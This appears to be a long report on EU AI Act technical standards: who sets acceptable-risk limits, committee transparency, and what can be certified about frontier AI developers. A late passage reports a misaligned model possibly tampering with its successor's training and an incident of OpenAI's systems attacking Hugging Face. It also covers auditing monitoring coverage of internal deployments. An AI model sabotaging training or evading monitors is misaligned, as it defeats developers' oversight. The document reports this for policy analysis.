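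Next, the provider traces how harm could come about. The draft distinguishes a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and the harm. For the CV tool, the hazard might be that the model ranks nurses almost at random, and the risk scenario might be that a hospital installs it. The hazardous situation arises when a recruiter with 1,000 applications reads only the top 100, and the harm is that a good nurse loses the chance of a job. Each step suggests a different remedy, so the company could retrain the model, stop selling it to hospitals, or show recruiters a random sample of low-ranked applicants.

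The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its risk acceptability criteria. In the earlier example, the company had no test data on nurses and rated the risk as medium. Without such data, the company would find its probability estimate hard to defend, so it would have a strong reason to run the test.

A separate clause covers testing, including a written test plan, rules for trials in real conditions and a final report. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to define their measures and thresholds before they test. This prevents a company from setting its threshold at 0.55 after seeing that its system scored 0.55.

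The draft prescribes a hierarchy of controls for risks that are too high. The Act puts better design first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. ISO/IEC 42001 would let the CV company's head of product add a warning to the manual and accept the remaining risk. The draft would first require the company to explain why it could not fix the model. This is probably the draft's clearest improvement on the international standard.

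Finally, the provider evaluates what remains of each risk and then, because small risks add up, the overall residual risk. If a system has 30 independent faults, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 3%. After launch, the provider keeps collecting information and has to act on it.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but its scope states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". About four pages describe the process for setting the criteria, and a separate annex covers the evidence behind them.

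A criterion can be objective without being strict. "The software overlooks no more than 20% of suitable applicants in any occupation" is objective because anyone with the right data can check it, and it would be just as objective if the limit were 90%. Two companies that set different limits could therefore sell identical software, run identical tests and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was fit for sale.

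There is some protection against the 90% version, because the provider has to take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as what people in the field currently accept as good practice. If most tools on the market overlook about 30% of suitable nurses, a provider would struggle to defend one that overlooks 90%. But this works only where an accepted practice exists. A provider with a new kind of product has nothing to compare it with, and if every tool on the market is poor, the comparison doesn't help the applicants.

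ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has an almost identical sentence in its scope, and CEN-CENELEC took at least one of the draft's definitions from it. Makers of pacemakers and insulin pumps have worked for years with this standard, which sets no acceptable level of risk. They also have decades of clinical trials to draw on, and a notified body usually examines their reasoning before they can sell the device.

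### Rights and probabilities

The method fits fundamental rights less well. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes the Act as an attempt to protect such rights with the tools of product safety. Safety engineers assess how likely and how severe a harm would be, but lawyers usually treat the violation of a right as a yes-or-no question.

Suppose that software for choosing interview candidates rejects 1 applicant in 500 because of a disability. That applicant may have suffered unlawful discrimination, and the fair treatment of the other 499 is no defence, even though an engineer might consider a failure rate of 0.2% low.

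The quality management draft takes its definitions of harm and severity from an early version of the risk management standard, and they count interference with fundamental rights as a harm. Severity depends on the nature and strength of the interference, how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether those people are children or others at particular risk. It need not be expressed as a number.

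Annex C of the May 2026 draft has about five pages on fundamental rights. One part covers differences in how the law protects them, and another covers how to set acceptability criteria for interferences. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, bans torture without exception but allows the law to limit privacy where this is necessary and proportionate. A provider could reasonably ask whether a system's benefit justifies its intrusion on privacy and whether a less intrusive design would do, but it could not set any acceptable rate of violations for an absolute right such as freedom from torture.

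The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements. The provider must still set criteria for risks to rights, but it can conform to the standard without following the annex's advice on setting them. It must also judge whether an interference with a right is proportionate, which courts often find difficult even after hearing both sides. An engineer can estimate how many applicants the software will wrongly reject, but has no special competence to decide whether the employer's savings justify those rejections.

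### Accuracy, bias and cybersecurity

The other drafts are at different stages, and the committee has rearranged some of them. In October 2025, the second part of prEN 18229 was to cover accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as the first, second and third parts. Providers still have no finished standard to consult on what the EU considers appropriate accuracy.

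More specialised drafts cover how to measure the performance of computer vision and language-processing systems. Shared methods could make two providers' results comparable even if no standard sets a minimum score.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, was also under development in July. It is to contain concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. The data quality standard depends on it to cover the Act's rules on finding and correcting bias in datasets, so a provider can't rely fully on the data quality standard until the bias standard is ready too.

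The cybersecurity standard is further along. Its draft went to national bodies on 7 May 2026, over eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a page from a company that sells standards. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the logging draft followed on 28 May, more than 15 months late. The Joint Research Centre had wanted the cybersecurity standard to set security objectives that a provider can verify through testing, because new kinds of attack appear too quickly for a fixed list of defences.

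The risk management standard is also still a draft. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026) lists a 12-week ballot from 7 May, but the German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on its edition from 11 September to 11 November.

### Faster drafting and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. By 2024 the Joint Research Centre was reporting that disagreements about what each standard should cover had caused delays. In October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

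CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains the new procedure. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. National bodies would still vote in a public enquiry. If that vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the draft without the usual second ballot, the Formal Vote. The committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version.

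The last step is the riskiest. If most countries approve the risk management draft, one country's experts might still show that a clause on testing can't work for systems that keep learning after sale. Under the normal procedure, the committee could correct the clause before the final vote. Under the fast procedure, it could publish the clause uncorrected, and the clause would gain legal effect unless the Commission caught the fault in its own review. CEN-CENELEC calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and stresses that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders.

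The boards also decided to postpone new proposals that have no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), though they acknowledged that some of these proposals meet a real market need. The pause lasts until the committee has finished dealing with comments on the requested standards. It could delay standards for particular uses, where thresholds are most likely to appear.

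CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the committee met in Copenhagen in November 2025, where the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that in the same week the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. A compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) includes the delayed standards among its reasons for changing the Act.

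As a result, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in July 2026. It delayed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. EN 18286 therefore has legal effect more than a year before anyone has to comply with the article it supports.

The delay gives providers time to prepare and the committee time to correct its drafts, but people such as job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. It also shows how much the law depends on the standards. The Act's requirements apply with or without them, and a provider may always use its own methods, but lawmakers were unwilling to enforce requirements whose technical meaning nobody had settled.

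### Who checks the provider's decision

For most of the listed uses, including hiring and education, Article 43 of the Act lets the provider assess its own system without a notified body. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the AI system conforms.

Under a rule specific to biometric systems, such as face recognition, a provider may assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body, which is an outside assessor.

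The presumption of conformity adds to the provider's advantage because, as the European Commission explains, public authorities have to disprove conformity. If the Commission cites prEN 18228 in its present form, the CV-ranking company could decide what share of good applicants its software may overlook, test the software against that figure and approve the result. An authority that disagreed would have to show that the company had misapplied the standard or that the system did not comply with the law despite meeting the standard.

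Self-assessment can work well when the limit is fixed, and a limit set by the maker is less worrying if an outsider examines it. Most of the listed uses of AI have neither a fixed limit nor an outside examiner.

| Product | Who sets the limit | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Child car seat in the United States | The regulator | The maker |
| High-risk medical device in the EU | Mostly the maker | A notified body |
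| CV-ranking software under the AI Act | The provider | The provider |

American car seat makers certify their own products, but the regulator can buy a seat, crash-test it and compare the head injury score with the limit of 1,000. An EU authority could test the CV software just as thoroughly and find that it overlooks 85% of suitable nurses, but it would still have to argue about whether that is too many, because it has no equivalent limit to apply.

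### Restraint or paperwork?

Defenders of the European standards can say that this restraint is deliberate and sensible. The Act covers border control, exam marking, power grids and much else, and a committee that chose one error rate for all of them would be wrong nearly everywhere. A common process is still useful because it makes every provider look for harm to other people, try to fix the design before writing a warning, and set its thresholds before it sees the results. Article 15 also helps customers by requiring the instructions to state how accurate the system is and by what measure.

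Critics can reply that a product law is supposed to keep bad products off the market. If the provider sets the criterion, runs the test and signs the declaration, a careless company may produce documentation that looks as good as a careful company's. The Joint Research Centre asked for standards that would make providers show that their thresholds were appropriate, and a standard that accepts any well-documented threshold would not do that.

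The defence is convincing for a horizontal standard, but it assumes that someone closer to the use will set the missing limits. The defenders are closer to the truth about AI in products that already have strict safety laws, such as medical devices, where sectoral standards, clinical evidence and notified bodies already exist. The critics are closer to the truth about the listed uses that providers assess themselves. For hiring software, for example, no sectoral body is ready to set the limits, and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC have put new proposals on hold.

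Even in such cases, the paperwork has some value. If a company has to write down that its software may overlook 85 of 100 good nurses, an authority can demand that record and a court can read it. Some managers would fix the software rather than sign such a document. How much this matters will depend on what authorities do once the rules apply in December 2027. The standards will certify little more than that the provider followed its own rules if authorities only check that the provider has set criteria. But if authorities sometimes reject criteria as too lax, other providers will learn where the limits are.

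## Who should decide what a standard leaves open?

Public authorities should make most of the value judgements that a standard leaves open, because they have the best claim to impose a limit on people who disagree with it. They can't do it alone, since others know more about the systems and the harm. For example, the European drafts let the maker of the CV-ranking software described earlier decide what share of suitable nurses the software may overlook, but at least five different parties could make that decision.

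| Who decides | Relevant knowledge | Authority | What happens if the question falls to them by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | How the software works and what an improvement would cost | None over job applicants | Each company sets its own limit and may keep it private |
| The standards body | Methods of measurement and current industry practice | The agreement of its members, plus legal effect if the Commission cites the standard | The committee writes a procedure or adopts what the industry already does |
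| The legislator or regulator | The aims of the law and, for a sector regulator, the field | A mandate from voters or from a law | The law contains a vague word, and authorities argue about it after the product is on sale |
| The courts | The facts of one case, with help from experts | Power to bind the parties and interpret the law | Nothing happens until somebody sues, and the answer may take years |
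| The people affected | What a wrong rejection costs them | A strong moral claim, but no formal power | They bear the errors, often without knowing |

### How the question returns to the provider

Lawmakers designed EU product law to keep political choices for themselves. They define the result a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out the technical means. An EU law on boats, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argues that the AI Act departs from this model because its requirements for "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy leave the political choice open.

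In spring 2022 Galvagna interviewed several people who took part in the early work of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, and they did not want to make the choice either. Ansgar Koene, who led the working group on conformity assessment, found that experts would "dance around" the meaning of appropriate accuracy because they felt they had no right to settle it. David Filip of Huawei thought a committee could work out how to minimise worker deaths from machinery, but not how much loss of privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury.

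James Davenport, a computer scientist on the committee, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The shortlist could contain equal numbers of men and women, or it could match the proportions among the applicants. No British or EU law specifies which, but the program has to follow some rule. Davenport thought it unreasonable for policymakers to ask standards bodies to decide something that policymakers had not decided themselves.

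Galvagna spoke to only a handful of people, mostly in Britain or Brussels, before the Commission had formally requested any standards. But the 2026 draft on risk management matches the prediction that the committee would write procedures and leave the limits to providers. Legislators left the question to the committee, which left it to the provider, although nobody had argued that the provider should answer it.

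There is some case for letting the provider decide. It can find out how often its software overlooks nurses, and it can change its limit within a week if new evidence appears. Companies make many decisions of this kind about ordinary products. But the CV company profits from a lenient limit, and its customer is the hospital. The nurses have no contract with the company and can't switch to another provider. A competitor that set a stricter limit would have higher costs and, if nobody published the limits, would gain little in return.

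### The case against standards bodies

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the committee on AI and that the Commission had not made the drafting open or balanced enough.

The group had already tried to count who was on the committee. In its sample of 143 members, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% represented civil society, according to the online summary *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. There, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents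 together made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may not conflict. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* reports that the committee has over 1,000 experts. The campaigners therefore saw only part of it, and a questionnaire covers only the people who answer. A freelance consultant might also appear as "independent" in one count and as a consultancy interest in the other. Outsiders can't check, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' affiliations. Even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

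A seat on a standards committee gives members little influence if they don't have time for the work. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), told Galvagna that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month. In a new field like AI, a standard needs close to five years, or 120 to 600 hours in total. A large company can pay somebody to do this full-time. Trade unionists mostly have other work, and experts who miss meetings lose the standing they need to influence the later stages, when the committee settles disputed comments.

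The entry rules exclude many other groups. To qualify for a seat funded by the EU, an organisation needs mandates from organisations in at least two thirds of EU countries. None of the civil society groups at Galvagna's workshop met that condition. Groups that do get a seat still can't vote in CEN or CENELEC, where only national delegations vote.

Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC gave two examples of what can follow. When one committee set maximum surface temperatures for household appliances, industry representatives wanted to keep existing practice even though ANEC had presented evidence from burns hospitals that it was unsafe. In another committee, experts mainly from Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for people with poor sight. Giovannini also said that six years of contributions to one standard had changed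 a single line. But Filip thought even industry experts were lucky to get one to three lines into a finished text, which weakens this last complaint.

Outsiders can't easily follow the arguments either. CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with participating bodies. Their code of conduct allows experts to use what they hear outside the official minutes, but not to reveal who said it or the speaker's affiliation without consent. The committee's newsletter on inclusiveness, edited at ETUC, refers readers who want details of a standard to their national standards body because every current project is confidential.

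### What the standards bodies can reply

CEN and CENELEC can reply that their procedure prevents any single company from pushing a standard through, because experts have to reach consensus and national delegations vote. Since 2022, EU law has let only representatives of national standards bodies make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Hennessy and Mügge explain that the Commission was worried about ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. The change limits the power of any single company more than the power of industry as a whole, since Giovannini finds that company representatives usually outvote civil society inside the national bodies too.

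The EU also pays four organisations to represent small businesses (about €1.65 million a year on average), consumers (€1.37 million), the environment (€833,000) and workers (€366,000) in standards work across all fields. The small business organisation leads the working group that drafts the AI standards on risk management and quality management, and ETUC, which represents workers, leads the task group on inclusiveness. These positions give outsiders some influence, but small companies that make AI may want lenient limits as much as large ones do, and none of the four organisations represents students or asylum seekers.

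Anyone can comment on a draft through their national standards body during the public enquiry, but Galvagna found that few people seem to do so. Under the emergency procedure for the delayed AI standards, the committee may wait until the next version to address these comments.

The most important safeguard is the European Commission's review, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers on the committee in February 2026. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fit together. For the final review, the Commission decided to use its own staff instead of the outside consultants it often hires. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, as Giovannini recalled it did with the one that had poor contrast on lift buttons.

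One of the Commission's criteria is that a standard should be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Read strictly, this is hard to reconcile with a risk management standard that lets each provider choose how much risk is acceptable. But the Commission also holds that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content, so although it can send back a standard that lacks a limit on acceptable risk, it can't write one in.

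In practice the officials may go further than this. Two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had intervened when drafts departed from the AI Act. The evidence is thin because the interviews were off the record, but the Commission acknowledges that it is much more involved than usual. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards, which rests partly on their independence from government.

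### Two rulings of the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has made it harder to treat harmonised standards as private documents. The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction built on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because a mineral in the stone swelled. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone.

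In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it, so the court could interpret it. The court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and to check the final text before citing it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the stone in dispute was good enough under Irish sales law, so a supplier can follow a standard and still lose in court.

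In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024, the court ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) that the public interest in reading the law overrides that objection. The European Ombudsman wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, that following a harmonised standard is voluntary but can be the only practical way to show that a product is lawful.

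Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, people can ask it for the text without paying a standards body. This should now apply to EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI. A national court can also ask the Court of Justice what a term in such a standard means. If the Commission cites the risk management standard, judges could have to decide whether a criterion that allows software to overlook 90% of suitable nurses is "objective" in the required sense.

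Third, the Commission shares responsibility for the result. It told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, although it still regards the technical content as a matter for the standards bodies.

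The rulings leave a gap in public access while a standard is being drafted. The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to drafts because they have no legal effect. It also says it must refuse to release drafts, minutes and agendas to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho pointed out that the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. If the Commission is right, people gain a right to read a standard only when it is too late to change it. They can see the draft earlier, during the public enquiry, but the enquiry doesn't show them who argued for what.

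### What the Ombudsman decided

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted standards committees to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, but the Commission refused. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committees need. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because a committee can include an engineer from an AI company and publicly list them as its employee. The Commission's only answer on publishing affiliations was that somebody would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

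Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to increase civil society participation, and was reviewing the standards in a meaningful way. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

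Defenders of the system can fairly cite this outcome. But the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so the decision doesn't establish that the committee is balanced or that it should choose limits on risks to fundamental rights. The Ombudsman also can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

### Why medicine can live with incomplete standards

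The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that courts and regulators supplement medical standards. A doctor who follows a standard may still be liable for harming a patient, so a standard can leave a question open without leaving it to the doctor alone.

Courts could play the same part for AI. A judge who hears a discrimination claim has to reach a decision, even if a committee has declined to say what fairness requires. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that following a standard under the AI Act would not necessarily protect a company that later turned out to have discriminated, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU.

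However, a patient usually knows that an operation went wrong and who performed it, while a nurse whom the software ranked 400th out of 1,000 knows only that the hospital didn't call. Few cases like the nurse's will reach a judge, and those that do may take a long time. In the breast implant scandal, France's highest civil court was still ruling on the certifier's responsibility 13 years after inspectors discovered the fraud.

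Many uses of AI, such as hiring, also have no equivalent of medicine's regulators. For these uses, the comparison with medicine is an argument for creating them.

### More seats and open drafts

Galvagna proposes that the EU fund more kinds of organisation, such as groups that work on privacy, education or fair elections. The current list of funded kinds dates from 2012, when most product laws dealt with physical safety. Under it, an environmental group is guaranteed a place in drafting standards for exam-marking software, but students are not. Galvagna also suggests grants for individual experts and a central office to train newcomers and collect comments from groups that can't attend every meeting.

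More varied committee members would probably improve the standards, because they can point out harms that engineers would miss. Koene, who chaired an IEEE group writing a standard on bias, found that participants without a computing background had prompted the group to add annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different countries. Adam Leon Smith, another committee member, would have liked an expert on homelessness to help with a standard for banking.

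They can't give the committee a mandate to decide how much of that harm is acceptable. The people affected also disagree among themselves, since the nurse whom the software wrongly rejects and the nurse who gets the job instead have opposite interests. Galvagna accepts that wider participation would probably not fill the gap. Giovannini concludes more harshly that policymakers should either pay for proper representation or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

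Publishing affiliations and drafts would be cheaper and would let outsiders see which companies had argued for a weak requirement. It might also have settled the dispute about who sits on the committee. CEN and CENELEC could lose some sales. Experts might also speak less freely, but CEN and CENELEC could reduce that problem by publishing successive drafts and a list of members while keeping individual remarks confidential.

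### Disclosing the ethical choices

*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) compares three options. One is for standards bodies to answer the ethical questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. Another is for them to write down only what people already agree on, which one major standards body seems to have usually done, judging by its history. This second approach leaves the disputed questions to developers and users, and may give everyone a false sense of safety.

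Laux and colleagues favour the third option, "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would require a minimum set of tests, documentation and public reports. These would give the people close to the use, who have a better claim to make the decision, the information they need.

Suppose the CV company had to publish how many suitable applicants its software overlooks in each occupation. The hospital would learn that the software overlooks 85 in 100 suitable nurses and would presumably buy something else, without anyone having to agree on a limit first.

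Disclosure works less well when the buyer doesn't bear the harm. Imagine hiring software that overlooks 30% of suitable nurses overall, but 45% of those who have taken a career break. A hospital with plenty of applicants for ten jobs will still find ten good nurses, so it may buy the software even after carefully reading a report of these error rates. The loss falls on nurses with career breaks, who had no say in the purchase. Disclosure helps them only if the report is public and a union, a regulator or a court can act on it.

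The standard also has to specify which figures to publish, which is itself a value judgement. This judgement is easier than setting a limit, because a report can include several measures of fairness even when no product could satisfy them all.

### Common specifications

If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which have the same legal effect. Representatives of the EU's member countries vote on them, and the public can usually comment on a draft online. Galvagna sees this as a chance to consult people who would never join a standards committee. The Commission also has a better claim than a private committee to settle a political question. But that claim is indirect, and the national representatives in similar procedures tend to come from trade and economy ministries.

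As of February 2026, the European Commission was not planning any common specifications. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and it was considering issuing guidance in the meantime. A common specification would suit questions that arise in every field, such as which error rates a provider must report for each group of people. But the Commission would be no better able than the standards committee to set one maximum error rate for every use.

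### Limits set by sector regulators

An authority that knows the field is better placed to set numerical limits. A medicines or transport regulator already weighs deaths against costs, hears from doctors or drivers as well as manufacturers, and answers to a government or parliament that can overrule it. It can also revise a number faster than a legislature can amend a law. The standards body would supply the test method, and the provider would have to run the test and publish the result.

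A regulator can be too close to the industry it supervises, be too cautious to approve anything new, or lack the expertise to notice a badly designed test. These problems are familiar, as are ways to reduce them, such as public consultations, published reasons and appeals to a court. The people affected have more opportunities to object to a regulator's decisions than to a standards committee's.

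Hiring is harder because it has no equivalent of a medicines regulator. The closest in Europe may be the national equality bodies, which help people who have suffered discrimination. Their network, Equinet, already takes part in the committee's work. An equality body could decide how large a gap between groups an employer has to justify. It would have less to contribute on how many good applicants the software should be allowed to overlook when the errors affect all groups equally.

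Legislators would probably have to give these bodies new powers and money for staff who can read a test report. They could start with the largest providers. Until then, requiring providers to publish the limits they choose would at least let the equality bodies and the nurses object to them.

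## What can be certified about developers of the most advanced models?

An outside body can certify how the developer of an advanced model manages its work, and could certify whether it has kept specific written promises. Nobody can yet certify that such a model is safe, because there is no accepted test or threshold for the worst things it might do. Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to examine some of those dangers, but they publish findings without giving a pass or fail.

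OpenAI and Anthropic already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, as do Microsoft and IBM. The certification system is young. According to CEPA, the UK's accreditation service approved its first certifier for the standard only in January 2026.

### Four problems for the formal standards bodies

Roberts and Ziosi studied what the formal standards bodies could add for advanced AI, using fairness in large language models as their case. Their 50 interviewees included people who write standards, people at competing institutions such as business consortia, and people in governments and companies who use the standards. They chose this mix because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. ISO funded the research, yet the study recommends a smaller role for ISO than it might have.

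The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer, and they respected the formal bodies' procedures. But they described four problems.

Companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but few other international AI standards. Industry groups and government institutes also publish guidance and benchmarks, often faster than standards bodies do, and several interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options. In some industries, a dominant customer forces its suppliers to get certified, but the customers of a general-purpose model are spread across the whole economy, so few can apply that pressure. Interviewees also doubted that a certificate for a model would stay useful for long, since developers change their models constantly. Some preferred to certify the organisation instead.

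Values are another problem, as they were with the four-fifths rule, because committees are used to settling technical questions and countries disagree about what is fair.

The third problem is participation. The ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called it the most diverse standards process they had known. But civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries lack the time and money to participate fully. By one estimate, a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Another interviewee said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Since each country has one vote, a multinational can also gain influence by placing its staff on several national committees. However, OpenAI and some other developers of advanced models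 were largely absent. Their products work without shared standards, so they had little reason to learn the procedures.

The last problem is speed. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, so a project that began this month would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. A committee also can't reach consensus on a method that experts still dispute, such as how to measure bias in free text. Faster procedures exist, but they are still slow compared with AI development, and they leave less time to notice that a company has written a rule to suit itself. Wider participation has slowed the work further because newcomers reopened questions that the others had almost settled, so solving the participation problem is likely to make the speed problem worse.

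### A division of labour

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, which experts already understand fairly well. These bodies would write standards for procedures and management, which certifiers can audit. Newer institutions, such as the engineering consortium MLCommons and government AI safety institutes, would write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" issues.

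A formal standard could require a developer to test every new model for bias before release. A separate specification would set out the questions, the number of runs and the scoring method, and its writers could replace it twice a year. A standard for shipping containers doesn't need a separate specification because it can state the dimensions itself.

Formal standards bodies have a useful role alongside the newer institutions, even though the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded in setting internet standards and ISO's attempts mostly failed. Companies needed common internet standards for their own networks to connect, but a safety standard mainly protects other people, so they have less reason to write a demanding one or to follow it without pressure. The formal bodies can help apply that pressure because governments already refer to their standards and certifiers already audit against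 them.

This conclusion fits the European experience described earlier, in which the committee finished its quality management standard first and providers are still waiting for the one on accuracy. The link between the two layers is the weaker part of the proposal. MLCommons has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committee, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the government institutes, which do much of the model testing work, seemed to have only weak ties to the committee.

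They don't present fairness as representative of every issue, and the gravest risks differ from it. People disagree about what a fair language model would do, but almost everyone agrees that a model should not help a terrorist make a pathogen. The main difficulty there is measuring the chance that it would, although people would still argue about how small that chance has to be.

### Does this leave out the gravest risks?

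Technical standards mostly cover issues that experts have studied in enough cases to reach agreement. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, nobody wants to wait for those cases. A certificate could therefore confirm that a developer has a procedure for such risks, but not that the procedure is adequate.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, makes a better argument for process certification in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst failures could happen while a company is still using the model internally. For instance, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. It cites an incident this year in which OpenAI's systems attacked the company Hugging Face, much earlier in development than outside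 tests usually take place. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

If that is right, an auditor can make an important check, whether monitoring covers every system, without solving the problem of measurement. Suppose a company runs 40 internal systems that use an unreleased model, and its monitoring software covers 37. An auditor can find the other three by comparing the list of systems with the list of those monitored. A management standard could require complete coverage, and a certifier could refuse a certificate until the company provided it. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the software would detect a model's attempt to hide something.

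A formal standard could require developers to use the latest version of a named test specification, so the committee would not have to rewrite the standard whenever the test changed. But the certificate would then depend on whoever wrote the specification.

### Can industry groups write the tests?

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, already publishes technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities. Its members know their models better than anyone else. But they all benefit from a lenient test, and they could leave out any test that most of them would fail. Outsiders would have trouble noticing the omission. Roberts and Ziosi warn of "forum shopping", in which a company chooses the institution with the most convenient rules.

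I would not dismiss industry specifications for that reason, though the trust has to come from somewhere else.

Whether a test works is largely a factual question, and a government institute could settle it by trying the test on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. The institute could also keep some questions secret, since developers might train their models on published ones, and a full set of questions about pathogens could help people who intend harm. Industry groups could then write much of the method, provided that someone else chooses the pass mark and confirms that the method detects known failures.

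### Laws that require a safety framework

Lawmakers have so far mostly required each developer to have a safety framework, rather than writing the tests themselves. In this document, the company explains which dangerous capabilities it looks for, at what point it will act and what safeguards it will then use.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish such a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but the law does not name a standard that the company has to meet. A developer could mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate would not show whether the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk were sensible. The framework must also explain how the company uses outside assessors, although SB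 53 does not require an independent audit. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework.

The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), this category covers models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and any others that the Commission designates. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, after less than a year of drafting. Its chapter on safety and security commits the developers who sign it to write a framework, assess each model and report the results to the EU's AI Office. It also calls for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions.

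The code is more specific than SB 53, but the developer still defines the levels of risk and justifies which ones it accepts. The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. No harmonised standard is being prepared to replace it, because the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC doesn't cover these models.

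### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made further promises to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The Accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

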